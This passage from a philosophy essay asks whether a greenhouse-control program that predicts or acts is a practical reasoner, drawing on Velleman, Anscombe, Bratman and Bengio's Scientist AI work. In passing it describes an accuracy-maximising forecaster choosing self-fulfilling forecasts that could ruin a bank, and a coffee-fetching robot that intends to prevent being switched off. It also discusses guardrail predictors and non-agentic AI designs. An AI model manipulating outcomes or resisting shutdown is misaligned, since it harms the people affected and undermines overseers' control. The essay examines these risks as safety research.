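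The self-predicting version comes much closer to an intention as Velleman defines it, because it predicts its own conduct and the prediction causes that conduct. If the program predicts "half open" because this setting would reach the goal, and its model includes the motor, it also has something like the desire for fulfilment that Velleman requires, and it represents its prediction as self-fulfilling. It doesn't aim to understand itself, but its motor turns the prediction into conduct, as that aim does in a person.

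The program's knowledge of where the vent will be resembles Anscombe's practical knowledge in one way, because the vent's position depends on it. But if the program predicts its choice by running a copy of its own code, an engineer with the same copy could predict it the same way. Campbell suggests in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* that practical knowledge involves intention much as ordinary knowledge involves belief. If she is right, even perfect self-prediction isn't practical knowledge unless the program also intends something.

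The program might also have a complete model of "controller 12" without identifying controller 12 as itself, like one of Lewis's two gods. Identifying itself correctly would solve that problem, but it wouldn't be enough to make the program's prediction a decision, since the student who expects to fail her exam has also identified herself correctly without deciding anything.

### What a wire doesn't supply

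The program represents the goal of 20 degrees, but if someone typed in the goal of killing the seedlings, it would represent that just as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes having a goal as breaking a symmetry: a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no preference, but one that gives twice as much weight to one category does. By this standard, the program that only answers has no goal of its own, while the greenhouse with a motor has one as long as the gardener's 20 degrees stays in its memory.

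Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a behavioural test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

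The test separates the program that only displays an answer from the one that opens the vent with a motor. Suppose the greenhouse were certain to reach 20 degrees even if the program displayed the wrong answer. A program built to answer correctly would still display the right one, so it doesn't answer in order to cool the greenhouse. But if the greenhouse were certain to reach 20 degrees with the vent shut, leaving it shut would work just as well for the motorised system. That system therefore opens the vent to cool the greenhouse, not to cause the draught that comes with opening it. The test also counts means as intended, so a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and, if someone tries to switch it off too early, to prevent that.

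However, the test relies on what is "good for the agent", so it presupposes that the system has preferences and can't be used to show that it has them. Ward and colleagues also say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. We therefore can't use their definition to determine whether the greenhouse system is settled on anything.

Suppose the greenhouse also has a sun blind, and the vent and the blind each take ten minutes to move. The forecast changes with every passing cloud. At 9:00 it slightly favours the vent, at 9:05 the blind, and at 9:10 the vent again. If the system acts on its latest answer every five minutes, neither finishes moving and the greenhouse overheats, even though each answer was correct about which action would work best if carried through. The system needs to settle on one action and stop re-evaluating the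 choice for a while, as Bratman's theory would suggest.

Engineers can build this in. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), Bratman's insight that intentions filter later options became foundational in AI through the belief-desire-intention framework, in which agents keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent with an intention should also track whether its attempts are succeeding. The greenhouse system could filter its options and track its attempts with a short record of what it has chosen and a rule for when to reconsider.

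With such a record, the system can also be incoherent. Suppose it stores the goal of 20 degrees and calculates that only the vent will achieve it, but runs out of computing time before choosing a setting. It then has an end but hasn't adopted the means it calculated to be necessary. This looks like Ana's dithering, though it is less clear that we should call it irrational rather than faulty. Ana can also restore coherence by giving up the trip, whereas the system, if the gardener has fixed its goal, can do so only by finding a setting. It would be more like Ana if it could drop the goal on finding that 20 degrees would use too much fuel.

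Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are genuine agents, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If the objection is only that someone else supplied the goal, it seems too strong. A gardener's assistant who is told to keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees also gets his goal from someone else, and he still reasons practically about how to achieve it. Rigidity is a better objection, because the assistant, unlike a system with rigid objectives, can refuse the goal or ask whether 20 degrees is what the tomatoes need.

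The remaining candidate is Anscombe's mistake in performance. Suppose the motor overshoots and opens the vent fully, so that the greenhouse is heading for 15 degrees. The program was right that opening the vent *halfway* would have worked, so it made no mistake by the standards for prediction. A system that only predicts will update its forecast to 15 degrees and again be right, like a shopper who changes "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the system instead closes the vent a little, it is correcting the temperature rather than the forecast. Even a thermostat does that, but it has no representation of a plan from which its performance could depart, whereas Anscombe's shopper knows what he was supposed to be doing. The greenhouse system has such a representation once it keeps a record of the setting it chose.

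### Choosing among forecasts that would come true

A predictor that cannot move anything itself can still affect what happens if people hear its predictions. Suppose a forecaster trusted by a bank's customers announces the bank's chance of failing. If it announces 10 per cent, most customers leave their money in the bank, and the chance is 10 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance is 99 per cent. Either forecast would be correct once announced. The forecaster has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom, except that its forecasts are about other people's conduct rather than its own.

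Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state the condition that such a forecast has to meet. If q is the announced probability, then:

q = the probability of the event, given that the forecaster announces q

The bank example has two correct forecasts, but some cases have none. Suppose drivers avoid the ring road whenever the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of a jam, which reduces the actual chance to 10 per cent. If the forecast is lower, they all take the ring road, and the actual chance is 90 per cent. No forecast is correct in this case. The paper suggests that the system should choose a forecast that is about as close as possible to correct. Here that is 50 per cent, which is wrong by 40 points.

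When two forecasts would both be correct, accuracy in this sense can't determine which to announce. One might let the forecaster choose whichever has the smaller expected error. If a forecast of q is correct, its expected squared error is q × (1 − q). That is 0.09 for 10 per cent and about 0.01 for 99 per cent, so the forecaster would announce 99 per cent and probably ruin the bank. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

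Such a forecaster resembles Velleman's agent, who favours the act that he would best understand. It has an aim and chooses between possible futures by how well they serve it, which looks like practical reasoning, but its choice takes no account of whether it would be better for the bank to survive. A forecaster could also follow a fixed rule, such as announcing the lowest correct figure, and would then save the bank without having preferred that outcome. So whether a forecaster with several true forecasts to choose from is reasoning practically depends partly on the basis for its choice.

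The 2025 proposal was to avoid the choice by asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the incentive to influence people, but the answer may be useless to them. On the ring road, the chance of a jam if nobody hears a forecast might be 90 per cent, but publishing that figure would keep the road clear. In the 2026 design, the predictor works out what each possible announcement would lead to, and a separate program chooses among the correct ones by explicit criteria, such as safety. The predictor supplies means-end facts, while the other program and the people who wrote its criteria settle the practical question.

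### Keeping predictors apart from agents

The idea of getting useful intelligence without an agent predates these designs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which would work like a map program that displays the best route and leaves the driving to its user. Researchers were also discussing "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, one worry was that users act on an oracle's answers, so even an oracle could count as an agent that affects the world indirectly. The greenhouse example suggests that this worry conflates influence with preference. The program has influence because the gardener follows its output, but it still has no preference about how she uses that output.

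Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who now works on the problem at LawZero, calls his version Scientist AI. In the 2025 proposal, one component generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. He and his co-authors say that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals, and ways of affecting the world. They want to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals, and limit the system's outputs to probabilities. The system also keeps no memory between questions, because they think an agent needs a lasting state to keep track of its goals.

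The paper acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. It proposes a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail, which would block any answer whose estimated risk of harm was too high.

The 2026 paper concentrates on how to train the predictor. In the training data, a statement is recorded as something someone claimed, not as a fact, unless it is, for example, a direct measurement or a proof. People's statements of their goals then become evidence about those people, and training does less to encourage the predictor to imitate them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. The paper then argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. If, for illustration, at most one possible predictor in a million is dangerous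 at any given level of error, and training makes the dangerous ones at most a hundred times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in ten thousand. According to the paper, the real figures should be small because a serious scheme would need many coordinated wrong answers, which nothing in the training encourages.

They also say that a system containing the predictor may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. When Rob Wiblin asked Bengio in an interview whether the approach was more compatible with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and said he could have communicated this better. The title of his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* names only uncontrolled agency as the thing to avoid. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a possible arrangement in which an agentic program proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the likely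 consequences, and independent checks and operational controls provide further protection.

Critics doubt that the predictor will stay free of goals. A comment on the LessWrong forum about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful enough system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever the system's model fails to match reality, even without hidden goals or inaccurate predictions. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the proposal will suffer the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself.

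The 2026 design partly answers the last point, since it requires the predictor to forecast the effects of its own published predictions. The comment seems right that self-knowledge is hard to keep out of a predictor, but a predictor can model itself without having a goal. The greenhouse program can predict its own choice of setting and still have no preference about the temperature. The critics' better argument is that a systematic error could work like a preference. If the program's forecasts were always two degrees too cold, the motorised greenhouse would be two degrees too warm every day, much as if someone had wanted it warmer.

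### Whether the wired-up program counts

The motorised greenhouse has the strongest case for being a practical reasoner if it also keeps a record of its choices and has a routine for trying again. It starts from a goal, works out which available action would achieve it, and takes that action because it would achieve the goal. It keeps to its choice when a cloud passes and looks for another means when the first one fails. If the gardener's assistant did the same, we would readily call it practical reasoning. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent is something that can model what would happen if it acted in various ways, and that artificial systems can do this. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a still broader notion, the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. The greenhouse fits both descriptions.

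The argument against is that the motor isn't part of the program's reasoning. Suppose an engineer rewires the motor so that it carries out the action the program ranks *last*. The program's calculations are the same as before and still correct, but the seedlings overheat. So if those calculations were a way of settling what to do before the rewiring, that was only because of how the motor was wired. This seems to me decisive against a bare predictor with a motor attached. It is less effective against a system that checks its results, because that system would detect the temperature rising after every attempt to lower it and could learn to correct for the rewiring. But the objection still shows that we should ask the question about the whole system. The predictor may be part of a practical reasoner without being one, just as Ana's memory for timetables doesn't decide to take the train.

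Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system's training matters too, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is useful for. Supervised learning improves the response to each input separately. On this view, a greenhouse controller that learned from the results of its own settings could be an agent, while one that learned to match an expert's recommendations would not be, even if the two behaved identically. The distinction makes more sense as a claim about why a system gives its outputs than as a claim about what it is currently doing, since only the first controller gives its outputs because such outputs have worked.

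In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) gives each system a profile instead of applying a single threshold, rating its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. Adding a motor to the greenhouse program greatly increases its direct effect on the world but does little for its planning, whereas adding a record of its choices mostly improves its planning. The profile describes the arrangements better than a yes or no would, but it leaves open how much of each feature practical reasoning requires.

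This is harder to apply to systems whose parts nobody designed one by one. An episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast discusses Iwan Williams's work on whether language models contain states that resemble intentions and differ from beliefs, for instance because their function is to direct what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach the question through the models' internal representations and dispositions to act. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* says there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents. It compares an agent's moves through a simple grid with the best possible moves and examines what the model represents internally. Both kinds of evidence seem necessary, because a system could represent a destination accurately, as the greenhouse program represents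 20 degrees, without being directed towards it.
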